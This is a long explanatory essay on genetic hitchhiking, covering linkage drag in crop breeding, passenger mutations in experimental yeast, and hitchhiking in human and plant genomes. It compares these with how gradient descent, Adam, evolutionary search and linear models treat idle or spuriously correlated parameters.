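Breeders often want a single gene from a wild plant, such as one for disease resistance. They cross the wild plant (the donor) with a crop variety, then repeatedly cross the offspring back to the crop, keeping only plants that have the gene. Each backcross halves the donor's share of unlinked DNA on average, so after six, about 1.6% of unlinked sites still carry a donor allele. Donor DNA next to the chosen gene disappears much more slowly, so any unwanted genes in it can persist too. Breeders call this linkage drag.

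In every backcross, the chromosome with the donor gene pairs with an ordinary crop chromosome. If exchanges fall at random, a point *x* morgans from the gene stays attached through one backcross with probability e^(−*x*), and through *t* backcrosses with probability e^(−*tx*). The expected length of donor DNA on one side is the sum of these probabilities over every point from the gene to the end of the chromosome, a distance *L*:

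expected length per side = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−*tx*) d*x* = (1 − e^(−*tL*))/*t*.

With six backcrosses and *L* = 0.5 morgans, the expected donor segment on each side of the selected gene is (1 − e^(−3))/6 = 0.158 morgans, or about 16 centimorgans, for a total of 32. After 20 backcrosses, the expected segment is still 5 centimorgans per side.

Natural sweeps usually carry far less DNA because they last much longer. The sweep with a 1% advantage in a population of 10,000 takes nearly 2,000 generations, compared with six for the breeder's driver. The same calculation gives an average of about 0.1 centimorgans per side for that sweep.

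Young and Tanksley (1989), in *RFLP analysis of the size of chromosomal segments retained around the Tm-2 locus*, measured how much donor DNA tomato varieties had kept around *Tm-2*, a gene from the wild species *Lycopersicon peruvianum* that protects tomatoes from tobacco mosaic virus. The shortest donor segment was about 4 centimorgans long, and the longest was over 51 and included an entire arm of chromosome 9. Young and Tanksley also tested leftover seed from intermediate generations of two breeding programmes, and found that breeders had rarely picked plants with a crossover close to the gene. Breeders could not have identified those plants by their resistance.

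DNA markers, which are known differences between donor and crop DNA at particular sites, let breeders identify plants with an exchange close to the gene. About 2% of offspring have an exchange within 1 centimorgan of the gene on either side, so a breeder who tests 150 plants has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In the next generation, testing about 300 plants gives the same chance of finding an exchange that close on the remaining side. Young and Tanksley estimated that two generations with markers could match 100 generations without them. This agrees with the formula, which gives 1 centimorgan per side after 100 backcrosses.

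(Breeders also use markers to remove donor DNA from the rest of the genome and, confusingly, call that "background selection", as Francis and Merk, in *Background Selection*, explain. It has nothing to do with the process that Charlesworth and colleagues named.)

Breeders in Japan faced a harder case with rice blast, a fungal disease. Some Japanese upland rice has durable resistance from an allele called *pi21*. Breeders had used upland rice as a source of resistance since the 1920s, but *pi21* never reached irrigated varieties, possibly because poor grain quality came with it. In *Map-based cloning and molecular breeding of pi21, a non-race specific resistance gene*, Fukuoka, Saka and colleagues point out that either a neighbouring gene or *pi21* itself might be lowering grain quality. Breeders cannot tell which by crossing alone unless recombination separates the resistance from the poor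 grain.

Fukuoka and colleagues used markers to search a breeding population of over 6,000 plants and found such exchanges. At least one gene for inferior eating quality was within 40,000 base pairs of *pi21*, and plants that had lost it kept their resistance without any penalty in the field. According to the 2009 paper on this work, as quoted in the blog post *Upstream blast*, plants with the good variety's DNA from less than 2,400 base pairs beyond *pi21* onwards tasted as good as that variety.

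Gene editing can avoid linkage drag because it changes a gene inside the crop without bringing in a donor chromosome. It suits *pi21* particularly well. The resistant version of the gene has lost its function, so disabling the gene in a good-tasting variety should have the same effect. Editing is harder when the crop lacks a working version of the useful gene, because breeders then have to insert one.

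Linkage drag is a selective sweep driven by breeders, who can ignore harms that natural selection cannot. In the wild, a sweep stops if a linked allele does more harm than the favoured allele does good. A breeder who tests only for resistance will carry a linked gene for bad taste to fixation however bad the taste is, much as a reward for correct arithmetic ignores compliments. Background selection removes neutral alleles linked to harmful ones, without any favoured allele rising. Because this also lowers diversity, low diversity in a stretch of DNA is weak evidence that hitchhiking alleles spread there, especially in humans, where background selection seems to explain most of the pattern.

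## How often do neutral and harmful alleles ride along?

To count passenger mutations, researchers need to know which mutations rose in frequency and how each one affects fitness on its own. In nature, most sweeps ended long ago and nobody can repeat them. Laboratory yeast is easier to work with because it can go through about ten generations a day, and researchers can freeze samples along the way to sequence later. They can also cross an evolved cell with its ancestor to separate mutations that arose together.

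Yeast can also reproduce without sex, by dividing. Each new cell then inherits the whole genome, so all of a cell's mutations are linked, even those on different chromosomes. Hitchhiking should be most common in such populations.

### Forty populations without sex

In *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) sequenced yeast that had grown asexually in a rich medium for 1,000 generations. Fourteen of the populations had about a million cells and 26 had about 100,000. The team sampled each population at 12 time points, roughly 80 generations apart, and found 1,020 mutations that reached a frequency of about 10%, of which 253 became fixed.

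Mutations usually appeared and rose in frequency in groups, called cohorts, whose members were in functionally unrelated genes. Several cohorts often competed in the same population, and a common cohort could still disappear when a fitter one overtook it.

To find likely drivers, Lang and colleagues looked for genes that had mutated in several populations. If the 723 mutations inside genes had landed at random among yeast's 5,799 genes, about two genes would have had three or more, but 24 did. These 24 genes held 14% of all the mutations. Only one of their 141 mutations was synonymous, meaning that it left the protein unchanged, compared with 19% of the 472 mutations in genes that mutated only once. Some of the other 86% of mutations were also drivers, because a useful mutation can easily occur in a gene that mutates only once or twice across 40 populations.

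About 37% of mutations in the 24 genes fixed, compared with 23% of other protein-changing mutations, a smaller advantage than might be expected. Lang and colleagues also measured how fast each mutation initially spread, which reflects the combined effects of the mutation and the genome in which it arose. Among mutations that initially spread equally fast, a neutral one in a good genome was just as likely to fix as a strongly beneficial one in a poor genome.

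Lang and colleagues then worked out which mutations raised fitness in one of the simpler populations. By generation 545, mutations in the genes *ELO1* and *GAS1* had fixed, another in *STE12* was spreading, and the cells had gained an average fitness advantage of 4.3%. The researchers crossed three of these cells with the ancestor and bred 80 offspring, which carried the three mutations in different combinations. The *GAS1* and *STE12* mutations each raised fitness, but the *ELO1* mutation had no effect, so it had fixed purely as a passenger. The counts across populations agreed with this, as *STE12* mutated in nine and *GAS1* in three, but *ELO1* only in this one.

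### One mutation at a time

A later experiment used the same kind of cross to test 116 mutations from 11 asexual lineages. About 80% had no detectable effect on fitness. Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues (2024) report in *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* that about 3% were significantly harmful, and only one lowered fitness by more than 1%. That leaves somewhat under a fifth as drivers.

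The researchers also sorted mutations into 31 cohorts and could not identify a driver in a third of them. Some of the missing drivers may have had benefits too small to measure, and others may have been large deletions or duplications, which this kind of sequencing tends to miss. Some mutations help mainly in combination. In one lineage, mutations in *hsl7* and *kel1* had a larger benefit together than their separate effects would predict. The 80% therefore probably includes a few weak drivers.

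That figure covers only mutations that had already become common enough to see, a tiny and unusual minority. The yeast strains that Plavskin and colleagues studied gained about four single-letter mutations per genome copy in 2,000 generations, or 0.002 per generation. At that rate, a population of 100,000 cells produces about 200 new mutations per generation and 200,000 over 1,000 generations. Lang and colleagues saw an average of 25 per population, so roughly one mutation in 8,000 reached a frequency of 10%. A new neutral mutation is therefore very unlikely to become a visible passenger, even though most visible mutations are passengers.

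### Adding sex

If linkage causes hitchhiking, recombination should reduce it. In another yeast experiment, researchers compared six populations that had sex every 90 generations with twelve that only divided. Each population descended from a single cell type, had an effective size of about 100,000 and evolved for about 1,000 generations, so the sexual populations had 11 rounds of sex. In each round, cells of opposite mating types fused, and the fused cells then formed spores with a new mixture of the two parents' chromosomes. Drug-resistance genes beside the mating genes let the researchers kill cells that had skipped a step, so fewer than 0.1% survived without mating.

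The sexual populations gained fitness significantly faster. The researchers sequenced four populations of each kind and counted a mutation as fixed if its frequency exceeded 80% at the last time point. These are the shares of observed mutations that fixed:

| Type of mutation | Without sex | With sex |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a protein | 79% | 22% |
| In a gene, but leaves the protein unchanged | 74% | 0% |
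| Between genes | 78% | 11% |
| All | 78% | 16% |

In asexual populations, a mutation's type made almost no difference to its chance of fixing. Far fewer mutations fixed in sexual populations, and 22 of those 27 changed a protein.

Recombination explains why. If a driver and a passenger are on different chromosomes and each mate has neither, the chance that they stay together through all 11 rounds of sex is 1 in 2,048. But they stay together between rounds, and in 90 generations a 5% advantage multiplies the odds of the driver and every passenger in the same genome about 80-fold. In the sexual populations, some mutations hitchhiked briefly to moderate frequencies, then stayed there or disappeared.

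The researchers also measured the effect of each mutation separately. They crossed an evolved cell from each sequenced population with its ancestor, grew the mixed offspring together for 70 generations, and tracked each mutation's frequency. In the asexual populations, every cohort that fixed contained at least one beneficial mutation, but significantly harmful mutations had fixed too. In the sexual populations, they found no harmful mutation that had fixed.

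One apparent exception was a mutation in the gene *MET2*, which fixed in a sexual population although it was harmful when the researchers put it into the ancestor. It was beneficial when they tested it in the evolved cells where it had spread, because other mutations had changed its effect, so the test in the ancestor had mislabeled a driver. The researchers could not rule out that some of the harmful passengers in the asexual populations were drivers of the same kind.

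### Are harmful passengers rare?

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict. Only one of the 116 mutations reduced fitness by more than 1%. Yet significantly harmful mutations had fixed among just four asexual populations, and asexual yeast adapted more slowly than sexual yeast. Plavskin and colleagues proposed that most mutations are harmful, but by too little for the usual assays to detect.

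Plavskin and colleagues worked with yeast lines that other researchers had grown for about 2,000 generations, starting a new culture every two days from the single colony nearest a mark on the plate. Because this picked a colony almost at random, selection had little chance to act, and harmful mutations accumulated nearly as easily as neutral ones. The team photographed thousands of tiny colonies from 70 strains to measure their growth rates very precisely. Although the strains had only about four single-letter mutations each, 56% grew significantly more slowly than the ancestor and 4% grew faster.

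They then estimated the distribution of effects that best explained these results. About 7.5% of mutations slowed growth by more than 1%, and over 80% slowed it by less. Nearly all of these smaller effects would look neutral in an assay that detects only larger ones, which matches the 80% in the survey of 116 mutations. Plavskin and colleagues thought that many such small effects could together explain the lower fitness of asexual yeast.

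Small fitness losses alone probably explain only part of it. According to the fitted distribution, harmful mutations that reduce fitness by less than 1% reduce it by about 0.05% on average, and more than half of all mutations have an effect smaller than one in a million. Each asexual population in the comparison fixed about 36 mutations, so their small losses would add up to roughly 1.5%. That is substantial next to the 4.3% that the population Lang and colleagues dissected had gained, but most of the total harm comes from the few mutations that reduce fitness by more than 1%. Plavskin and colleagues estimated that about half of these are harmful enough to cancel out a typical beneficial mutation, so selection would remove them. If the other half can hitchhike, these harmful passengers would make up about 4% of mutations. The survey would then have contained four or five of them, and finding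 only one could be due to chance.

Hill–Robertson interference between beneficial mutations also slows asexual adaptation.

The estimated share of mutations with no effect at all is 6%, but the data are consistent with anything from 0% to 94%, because even precise measurements can barely distinguish a tiny effect from none. Plavskin and colleagues argue that the share cannot be very high, because many strains with only a few mutations grew at a different rate from the ancestor.

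### A passenger that makes its own drivers

Sweeps do not raise a neutral allele's frequency on average, but they can raise the frequency of a mutator, an allele that increases the mutation rate. Its carriers produce more mutations, including beneficial ones, which arise in the same genome as the mutator.

Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, deleted *MSH2*, a gene that helps to correct errors in copied DNA. This raised the mutation rate at a test gene about 60-fold. They mixed this mutator strain with normal yeast in roughly equal numbers and followed it for 150 generations. In asexual diploids (cells with two copies of each chromosome), the mutator rose in all ten populations and approached fixation in seven. It had no clear advantage in diploids at the start, but after 180 generations the mutator cells tested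 were about 9% fitter than normal cells. The mutator had spread along with beneficial mutations.

The mutator declined in every sexual population. It also declined in all ten asexual populations of haploids, cells with a single copy of each chromosome, even though no recombination occurred there. Its decline in the sexual populations therefore doesn't by itself show that recombination separated it from its drivers. Many serious mutations do harm only when a cell lacks a healthy second copy of the gene, so a mutator probably harms haploid cells more, and sexual yeast goes through a haploid stage in every cycle. Raynes and colleagues concluded that the mutator's harm alone was enough to explain its decline in the sexual populations.

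The comparison with sex every 90 generations is better evidence for the effect of recombination because its sexual and asexual populations both grew as haploids between rounds. They were equally exposed to harmful mutations, but only the sexual populations could shed them by recombining.

### Wild flowers and human genomes

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to infer a sweep from its aftermath, but there is unusually good evidence about the timing of one plant case. Some monkeyflowers (*Mimulus guttatus*) growing at copper mines have an allele that kills certain hybrid offspring. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* (2013) attributes its spread to linkage with a favoured allele at a nearby site. Mining began in the 1860s, so the sweep took at most about 150 generations.

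In simulations where the passenger allele started at a frequency of 5%, it reached high frequency if it was within 0.5 centimorgans of the favoured allele. The formula for the chance that the two alleles stay linked gives a similar answer, about 69% for a recombination rate of 0.005 and a sweep of 150 generations. A soft sweep could also carry the passenger along.

*Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome*, by Sung Chun and Justin Fay, is the best-known attempt to detect harmful passengers across the human genome. They examined 48,558 sites where people have differences that change a protein. They classified a variant as harmful if it altered a position that had stayed much the same across other vertebrates, and 29% of the variants met this criterion. The same test classifies 72% of known disease mutations and 6.7% of the protein differences between species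 as harmful.

A region counted as swept if at least two of nine published searches for recent selection had identified it. Such regions had 44 harmful variants for every 100 neutral ones, compared with 41 elsewhere, a 1.09-fold increase. In regions that all nine searches had identified, the increase was 1.87-fold.

The ratio was higher because swept regions had fewer neutral variants. The number of harmful variants was about the same inside and outside those regions. Chun and Fay explain this by how common the variants were before the sweep. Common variants are mostly neutral, so much of the diversity a sweep removes is neutral. Rare variants are more often harmful, so a sweep makes some harmful alleles common that would otherwise have stayed rare.

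However, two of the predictions from their simulated sweeps failed. Swept regions did not have fewer harmful variants, and the excess of harmful over neutral variants was not clearly larger among common alleles. It was between 7% and 10% for rare, intermediate and common alleles.

It is also unclear how many of the regions were really swept. Chun and Fay accept that some may be neutral regions that look swept by chance. Murphy and colleagues later found that almost none of the new alleles that fixed in the human lineage had left a detectable sweep, which adds to the doubt. But some of the searches look for sweeps that are still under way, which Murphy and colleagues didn't test. Even if all the regions were swept, they contain only about a tenth of the harmful variants. Chun and Fay think past population bottlenecks or changes in the environment better explain most of the common harmful variants.

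Hitchhiking may still matter for particular diseases. Geneticists have proposed that it explains why a group of linked alleles that raises the risk of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, is common, and Chun and Fay suggest several other candidates. One is the delta F508 mutation in the gene *CFTR*, which causes cystic fibrosis in people with two copies. It has a frequency of about 1.4% in people of European ancestry, which is high for such a severe disease, and *CFTR* lies in a region that appears to have been swept. But the mutation's position in that region is also consistent with a rival explanation, that a single copy protects against cholera. In that case the mutation spread partly through its own effect and would be a driver.

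Another candidate is an allele of the pigmentation gene *TYR* that Chun and Fay's test classifies as harmful. It is associated with mild ocular albinism and a higher risk of skin cancer, and has a frequency of 21% in their European sample. An allele about 106,000 base pairs away in the same gene is associated with a lack of freckles. Selection may have favoured that allele, which has reached 42%. The harmful allele could have hitchhiked with it only if the two occurred on the same chromosomes, and their closeness and frequencies cannot establish that.

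Patterns in how alleles occur together may be better evidence. Weissman, Lohmueller and Garud (2026), in *The effects of hitchhiking and repulsion of deleterious alleles on linkage disequilibrium*, simulated sweeps on chromosomes with many harmful mutations and measured linkage disequilibrium, which is how much more or less often particular alleles occur together than expected by chance. Among variants of intermediate frequency, those that change a protein were on average more strongly associated with each other than synonymous ones were. Protein-changing variants are more often harmful, and a harmful allele is more likely to have become common by hitchhiking than by drift, so most common harmful alleles are on the same sweeping chromosome.

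The pattern reversed when two variants were very close together or far from the favoured site. Selection tends to remove chromosomes that combine several harmful alleles, so harmful alleles usually end up on different chromosomes. Weissman and colleagues found the same reversal in sweeps in the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*, though not in all of them. The exceptions included sweeps that other researchers had linked to complex adaptations, in which several sites were probably under selection together.

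## Can a parameter that does nothing be carried along in training?

In the asexual yeast, most of the mutations that became common were passengers, because a dividing cell copies its whole genome. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter by its own derivative instead of copying all the parameters together. The closest counterpart of a neutral hitchhiker would be a parameter that has no effect on the loss but changes anyway because useful parameters around it are changing.

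### The derivative of an idle parameter

Take a network with only two parameters, *w* and *v*, and the output *wx* + *vz*, where *x* and *z* are two numbers that describe the input. Suppose *z* is 0 in every training example. If the loss is the squared difference between the output and the target, the derivatives are

∂*L*/∂*w* = 2 × (output − target) × *x*

∂*L*/∂*v* = 2 × (output − target) × *z* = 0.

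Suppose *w* starts at 0 and *v* at 0.7, and we train on an example with *x* = 1 and a target of 3. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 0.6, then 1.08, then 1.46, and approaches 3, while *v* stays at exactly 0.7.

The same holds in a network of any size. If changing a parameter doesn't change the loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero, and the update rule subtracts zero from it. This is true however close the parameter is to useful ones and however much those improve, so the rule has no equivalent of linkage.

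Harmful changes don't spread either. Selection would act on a useful allele and its harmful neighbour as a pair, but a single step of gradient descent improves the useful parameter and moves the other away from the harmful change. The derivatives describe the loss at the current values, so they predict the effect of a step accurately only when the step is very small. A large step that moves every parameter at once can overshoot and raise the loss.

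Gradient descent also leaves an idle parameter at its starting value. If someone later uses the small network on inputs where *z* is not 0, the leftover 0.7 will affect the output. Gradient descent therefore removes unwanted behaviour efficiently only when that behaviour changes the training loss.

Large language models contain real examples. They read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token has its own list of parameters, called its input embedding. Developers often choose the tokens using different text from the text they train on, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for these tokens in a wide range of models. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, a token's input embedding has a derivative of zero in any training step where the token doesn't appear. The input embedding of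 a token that hardly ever appears therefore stays near its small starting value, or shrinks if the developers use weight decay (explained below).

In OLMo, a model with public training data, the size of a token's embedding closely tracked how often the token had appeared. Land and Bartolo then prompted each model to repeat suspect tokens. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary failed, meaning the model gave the token a probability below 1%. Such tokens can also make a model produce garbled text.

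If a token never appears in the training data, its input embedding is unused, but training still changes its output embedding. The output embeddings help set the probability of every token at every step, so training adjusts the absent token's output embedding to make that token less likely.

### Random changes carry passengers

Local search carries along changes that don't affect the loss, because it tests many changes together. Geometry shows how much of an accepted change has no effect. Suppose a program adds a random change to all 1,000 parameters of a network at once and keeps the result only if the loss falls. The change is a vector of length 1 in a 1,000-dimensional space. If it is small enough that the curvature of the loss can be ignored, only its component along the gradient (the direction in which the loss changes fastest) affects the loss.

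A random change to a network's 1,000 parameters can be drawn as an arrow of length 1. The squares of its components in 1,000 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each square averages 1/1,000. The component along the gradient therefore has a root-mean-square size of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, and a slightly smaller average size of about 0.025. Half of all random changes point downhill, and the program keeps those. On average, a kept change moves the network about 0.025 in the direction of steepest descent, while 99.9% of its squared length is passenger movement in the other 999 directions. A gradient step of the same length would move the network 1 in the direction of steepest descent, or 40 times as far.

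The sideways parts are as likely to point one way as the other, so their expected sum is zero, as it is for neutral alleles in a sweep. They don't cancel out in a single run, though. After 100 accepted changes, the network has moved about 2.5 downhill and 10 sideways. The two distances match only after about 1,600 changes, at about 40 each, if the gradient keeps pointing the same way.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that this kind of search follows the gradient on average when the random changes are small. If σ is the typical size of the change to each parameter, the average progress is about 0.4σ per trial, or 0.8σ per accepted change, which matches the 0.025 above. The search also adds random noise with a variance of σ²/2 per trial to every parameter, useful or not.

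Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, extended the result to a program that makes *M* mutated copies of a network and keeps the best one, unless the original is better. This program also follows the gradient when averaged over independent runs. In a test with two parameters, single runs wandered around the path of gradient descent, and only the mean of 10,000 runs lay close to it. A network trained in a single run keeps whatever sideways changes that run picked up.

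Stricter selection does little to remove passenger changes. With *M* copies, the sideways variance per generation is σ²(1 − 2^(−*M*)), which rises from half of σ² with one copy to almost all of it with ten. Even the best of 1,000 random changes to 1,000 parameters is about 99% passenger.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic proved in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* that the best of many random changes approaches the gradient step as the number of trials goes to infinity. But they give a formula for the chance that a random change points within a given angle of the gradient, and with 1,000 parameters, a change within 45 degrees turns up only about once in 10¹⁵² trials. Up to half of that change's squared length would still be perpendicular to the gradient, carried along as a passenger.

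How much do these passengers slow the search? Whitelam found that this depends on the curvature of the loss in each direction. Where the loss is flat, a sideways move has no effect, like a neutral allele. Where it curves upwards, sideways moves raise the loss on average, like harmful alleles. He estimated that the search is slower than gradient descent by a factor of

2π × (sum of all the curvatures) ÷ (largest curvature).

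If all 1,000 directions curve equally, the factor is about 6,300. In neural networks, a few directions curve sharply and most are nearly flat. If the *k*-th largest curvature is proportional to *k*^(−1.3), a decay at the steep end of what researchers have measured, the factor stays below about 25 for any number of parameters. Most passengers in such a network would therefore be close to neutral. The estimate assumes a bowl-shaped loss with fixed curvature. Whitelam calls the estimate a scaling argument because real networks can break that assumption.

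### The royal road

When a driver mutation arises in a genome, its passengers are usually already on the chromosome. Genetic algorithms, which evolve a population of candidate solutions, can reproduce this kind of hitchhiking.

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, designed a problem that they expected a genetic algorithm to find easy. Each candidate was a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A string scored 8 points for each block of all ones, with extra points for completing certain adjacent pairs of blocks, then each half, then the whole string. Mitchell and colleagues expected the extra points to act as stepping stones. In each generation, the program copied high-scoring strings more often, exchanged segments between pairs of strings (the equivalent of recombination), and occasionally flipped a bit.

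Giving extra points for completed pairs of blocks and completed halves of the string slowed the search. Over 50 runs with a population of 128, the program took an average of 590 generations to find the string of all ones with the extra points and 427 without them. A string with a completed pair scored 32 from those two blocks, while a string with one block scored 8. Once a pair appeared, copies of its string took over nearly the whole population within a few generations, and these copies often had many zeros in the other half. Blocks that other strings had already completed there became rare or disappeared, and the program had to find them again.

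In the follow-up *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest removed all the extra points and compared the genetic algorithm with a much simpler program, a hill-climber. It keeps a single string, flips one random bit at a time, and keeps the flip unless the score falls. Averaged over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed 61,334 score evaluations and the hill-climber 6,179, about a tenth as many. Mitchell and colleagues attributed the genetic algorithm's slowness at least partly to hitchhiking, in which zeros spread along with a completed block. The problem was worst for zeros close to the block, because exchanges of segments rarely separate them from it.

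The hill-climber tests one flip at a time, so it never keeps a zero because of a one somewhere else. Bits in unfinished blocks change at random, since those flips don't affect the score. This drift is useful because it lets the program wander until it happens to complete a block. Mitchell and Forrest report in *Fitness Landscapes* that two other hill-climbers, which accepted only flips that raised the score, never finished within 256,000 evaluations.

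The hill-climber doesn't always do better. On a harder 128-bit problem with weaker selection, the genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often. In another variant, Mitchell and colleagues placed 24 irrelevant bits between neighbouring blocks, which makes it easier for an exchange to separate the blocks. Hitchhiking fell significantly, but they had also enlarged the population to 2,000 and weakened selection, so the spacing may not explain the whole drop.

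Gradient descent would do badly on the royal road function because most single bit flips leave the score unchanged, so there is almost no slope to follow. Like the hill-climber, though, it credits each change separately.

### When idle parameters do move

Each training step uses only a batch of examples. A parameter with no effect on any example still has a derivative of exactly zero. But if a parameter helps on some examples and hurts equally on others, its derivative is zero on average but may not be zero on a given batch.

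Suppose that derivative is +0.2 or −0.2 at random, the step size is 0.01, and moving the parameter doesn't change these odds. After 10,000 steps, the parameter will typically have moved about 0.2. With a steady derivative of 0.2, it would have moved 20. The random movement is like genetic drift, and no driver sets its direction.

Noise can also cause steady movement when two parameters are multiplied together. Suppose a network's output is *a* × *b*. Doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves the output unchanged, so the balance between them has no effect even though each parameter does. If *e* is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, one step changes *a* to *a* − *ηeb* and *b* to *b* − *ηea*. That multiplies *a*² − *b*² by (1 − *η*²*e*²), which is below 1 whether *e* is positive or negative. With a step size of 0.01 and noise that keeps the magnitude of *e* at about 1, this imbalance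 halves roughly every 7,000 steps.

The direction of drift varies between networks. *Action Shaping* (2026) describes tests with random errors added to the training targets. In one small network, a gate (a parameter that multiplies the output of another part) shrank by about a third, and in another the gate grew 3.5-fold.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns derivatives into steps, matters too. Adam, which the paper *Adam* (2014) introduced, uses

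step = *η* × *m* / (√*v* + *ε*),

where *m* is a running average of the parameter's recent derivatives and *v* here is a running average of their squares. Making every derivative a million times smaller barely changes the step, because *m* and √*v* shrink together. According to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025), *ε* is typically 10⁻⁸, so a parameter whose derivative has always been exactly zero gets a step of 0/10⁻⁸, which is zero.

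A parameter that does almost nothing can still drift under Adam. Suppose its derivative is +10⁻⁶ or −10⁻⁶ at random and *η* is 0.001. Over 10,000 steps, plain gradient descent typically moves it by a ten-millionth, and Adam moves it by about 0.1. A steady derivative of the same size would move it by about 10 under Adam, so a consistent effect still moves the parameter much further than noise does.

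Adam's running averages also keep a parameter moving after its derivative returns to zero. With the usual settings, a single non-zero derivative after a long run of zeros moves the parameter by a total of about 30 times *η*. For instance, the input embedding of a token that appears only once, late in training, moves much too far for a single example, but the direction still comes from the embedding's own effect on that example.

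Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction of its value at each step, whatever its derivative. At 0.01% per step, an idle parameter falls to 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 100,000. A useful parameter survives because its gradient updates counteract the decay. Weight decay is thus like a slight fitness cost on every parameter, and an idle parameter has no benefit to offset it.

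None of these effects moves an idle parameter because another parameter is useful. The gradient measures each parameter's own effect on the loss, so training doesn't systematically carry idle parameters along with useful ones. It can still carry along features that correlate with the target, such as the grass in photos of cows, and traits of an answer when it rewards the answer as a whole.

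## Why does gradient descent reinforce features that only correlate with the target?

Unlike an idle parameter, one that responds to the grass under a cow affects the training loss. How far training moves it depends on how strongly grass correlates with cows in the training data and on which other features the model can detect. A model with only two parameters shows both effects.

### From covariance to regression weights

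Describe each photograph of a cow or camel by two numbers. *Shape* is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and *ground* is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The target is also +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, so shape is a core feature that equals the target exactly. Half of the photographs show cows, and the ground matches the animal in 90% of them. The model's output is

*c* × shape + *g* × ground,

and training has to find the weights *c* and *g*.

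All these numbers average zero, so the covariance of any two is the average of their product. The covariance of shape and target is 1. For ground and target, the product is +1 in 90% of photographs and −1 in 10%, so the covariance is 0.8, and it is the same for ground and shape. Since every variance is 1, these covariances are also correlations.

Let the loss be half the average squared error (the half cancels the factor of 2 in the derivative). For one photograph, the derivative with respect to *g* is (output − target) × ground. Averaging over all photographs gives the two updates:

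change in *c* = *η* × (1 − *c* − 0.8*g*)

change in *g* = *η* × (0.8 − 0.8*c* − *g*).

If both weights start at zero, the first step is *η* × 1 for shape and *η* × 0.8 for ground, so a step size of 0.1 gives weights of 0.1 and 0.08. In this step, each weight moves in proportion to its feature's covariance with the target, whatever the reason for that covariance. The second step adds only 0.084 and 0.064, because the output now accounts for part of the target. The weights stop changing when both brackets equal zero, at *c* = 1 and *g* = 0.

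The same holds for any number of features. Let *S* be the list of each feature's covariance with the target, and *P* the table of the features' covariances with one another. Training starts in the direction *S* and stops at the weights *β* that satisfy

*S* = *P* × *β*.

Statisticians call these weights partial regression coefficients. Each one measures how much the prediction changes with one feature while the others stay fixed.

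### The same equation in evolutionary biology

*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) used this equation to measure natural selection. Until then, field biologists had typically estimated selection on one trait at a time, according to *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023).

The selection differential, *S*, is the change in a trait's average that selection causes within a generation. In *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, Rogers (2023) shows that *S* equals the covariance of the trait with relative fitness. The average after selection is the average of trait × relative fitness, and relative fitness averages 1, so subtracting the trait's original average leaves the covariance. The selection gradient, *β*, is the effect of a trait on relative fitness with the other measured traits held fixed.

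A trait's selection differential and selection gradient can have opposite signs. Arnold collected 94 shield bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) gives the results in units of each trait's standard deviation. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes, with a differential of −0.06, but the selection gradient for thorax size was +0.58, meaning that among bugs alike in their other measurements, those with a larger thorax were more likely to survive. Bugs with a large thorax usually had large wings (a correlation of 0.71), and the gradient for wing size was −0.74. Wings therefore contribute −0.74 × 0.71, or −0.53, to the thorax differential. Two smaller traits contribute −0.12 between them, and 0.58 − 0.53 − 0.12 is −0.07, which matches −0.06 apart from rounding.

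A trait can also be a passenger in this sense, with a clear selection differential but a selection gradient near zero. During a drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major in 1977, most of the finches died, and the survivors were larger on average in every beak and body measurement. According to CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a companion note to an evolution textbook, selection mainly favoured heavier birds and deeper beaks. There was no evidence of selection on beak length, which may have increased only because it correlates with the other traits.

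The linear model and the biologists' method correspond as follows:

| In a population | In the linear model |
|---|---|
| Trait | Feature |
| Relative fitness | Target |
| Selection differential, *S* | First training step from zero, divided by the step size |
| Selection gradient, *β* | Weight at the end of training |

The names are a trap here, because the first step of gradient descent matches the selection differential and not the selection gradient.

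These quantities also play different roles in a population and in a model. Lande and Arnold calculated *β* after the event, but the bugs' average thorax changed by *S*. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, writes the change in a population's average traits as the table of trait covariances multiplied by the derivatives of log fitness. This approximation assumes that offspring resemble their parents on average. Plain gradient ascent would move each trait by its own derivative alone. The covariances add a contribution from every correlated trait, so a neutral trait keeps changing for as long as selection acts on a trait it correlates with. When that selection ends, nothing brings the neutral trait back, whereas training the linear model pushes the weight on ground back to zero.

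### A passenger that training removes

For small steps, the updates have an exact solution. Let *t* be the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so that *t* = 1.4 means 140 steps of size 0.01. Then

*g* = (e^(−0.2*t*) − e^(−1.8*t*))/2.

The weight on ground peaks near 0.34 at *t* = 1.4, when the weight on shape is 0.58. It falls to 0.07 at *t* = 10 and 0.01 at *t* = 20, and then vanishes. If training stops at the peak, the model still labels every photograph correctly, but its output for a cow on sand is 0.58 − 0.34 = 0.24, compared with 0.92 for a cow on grass.

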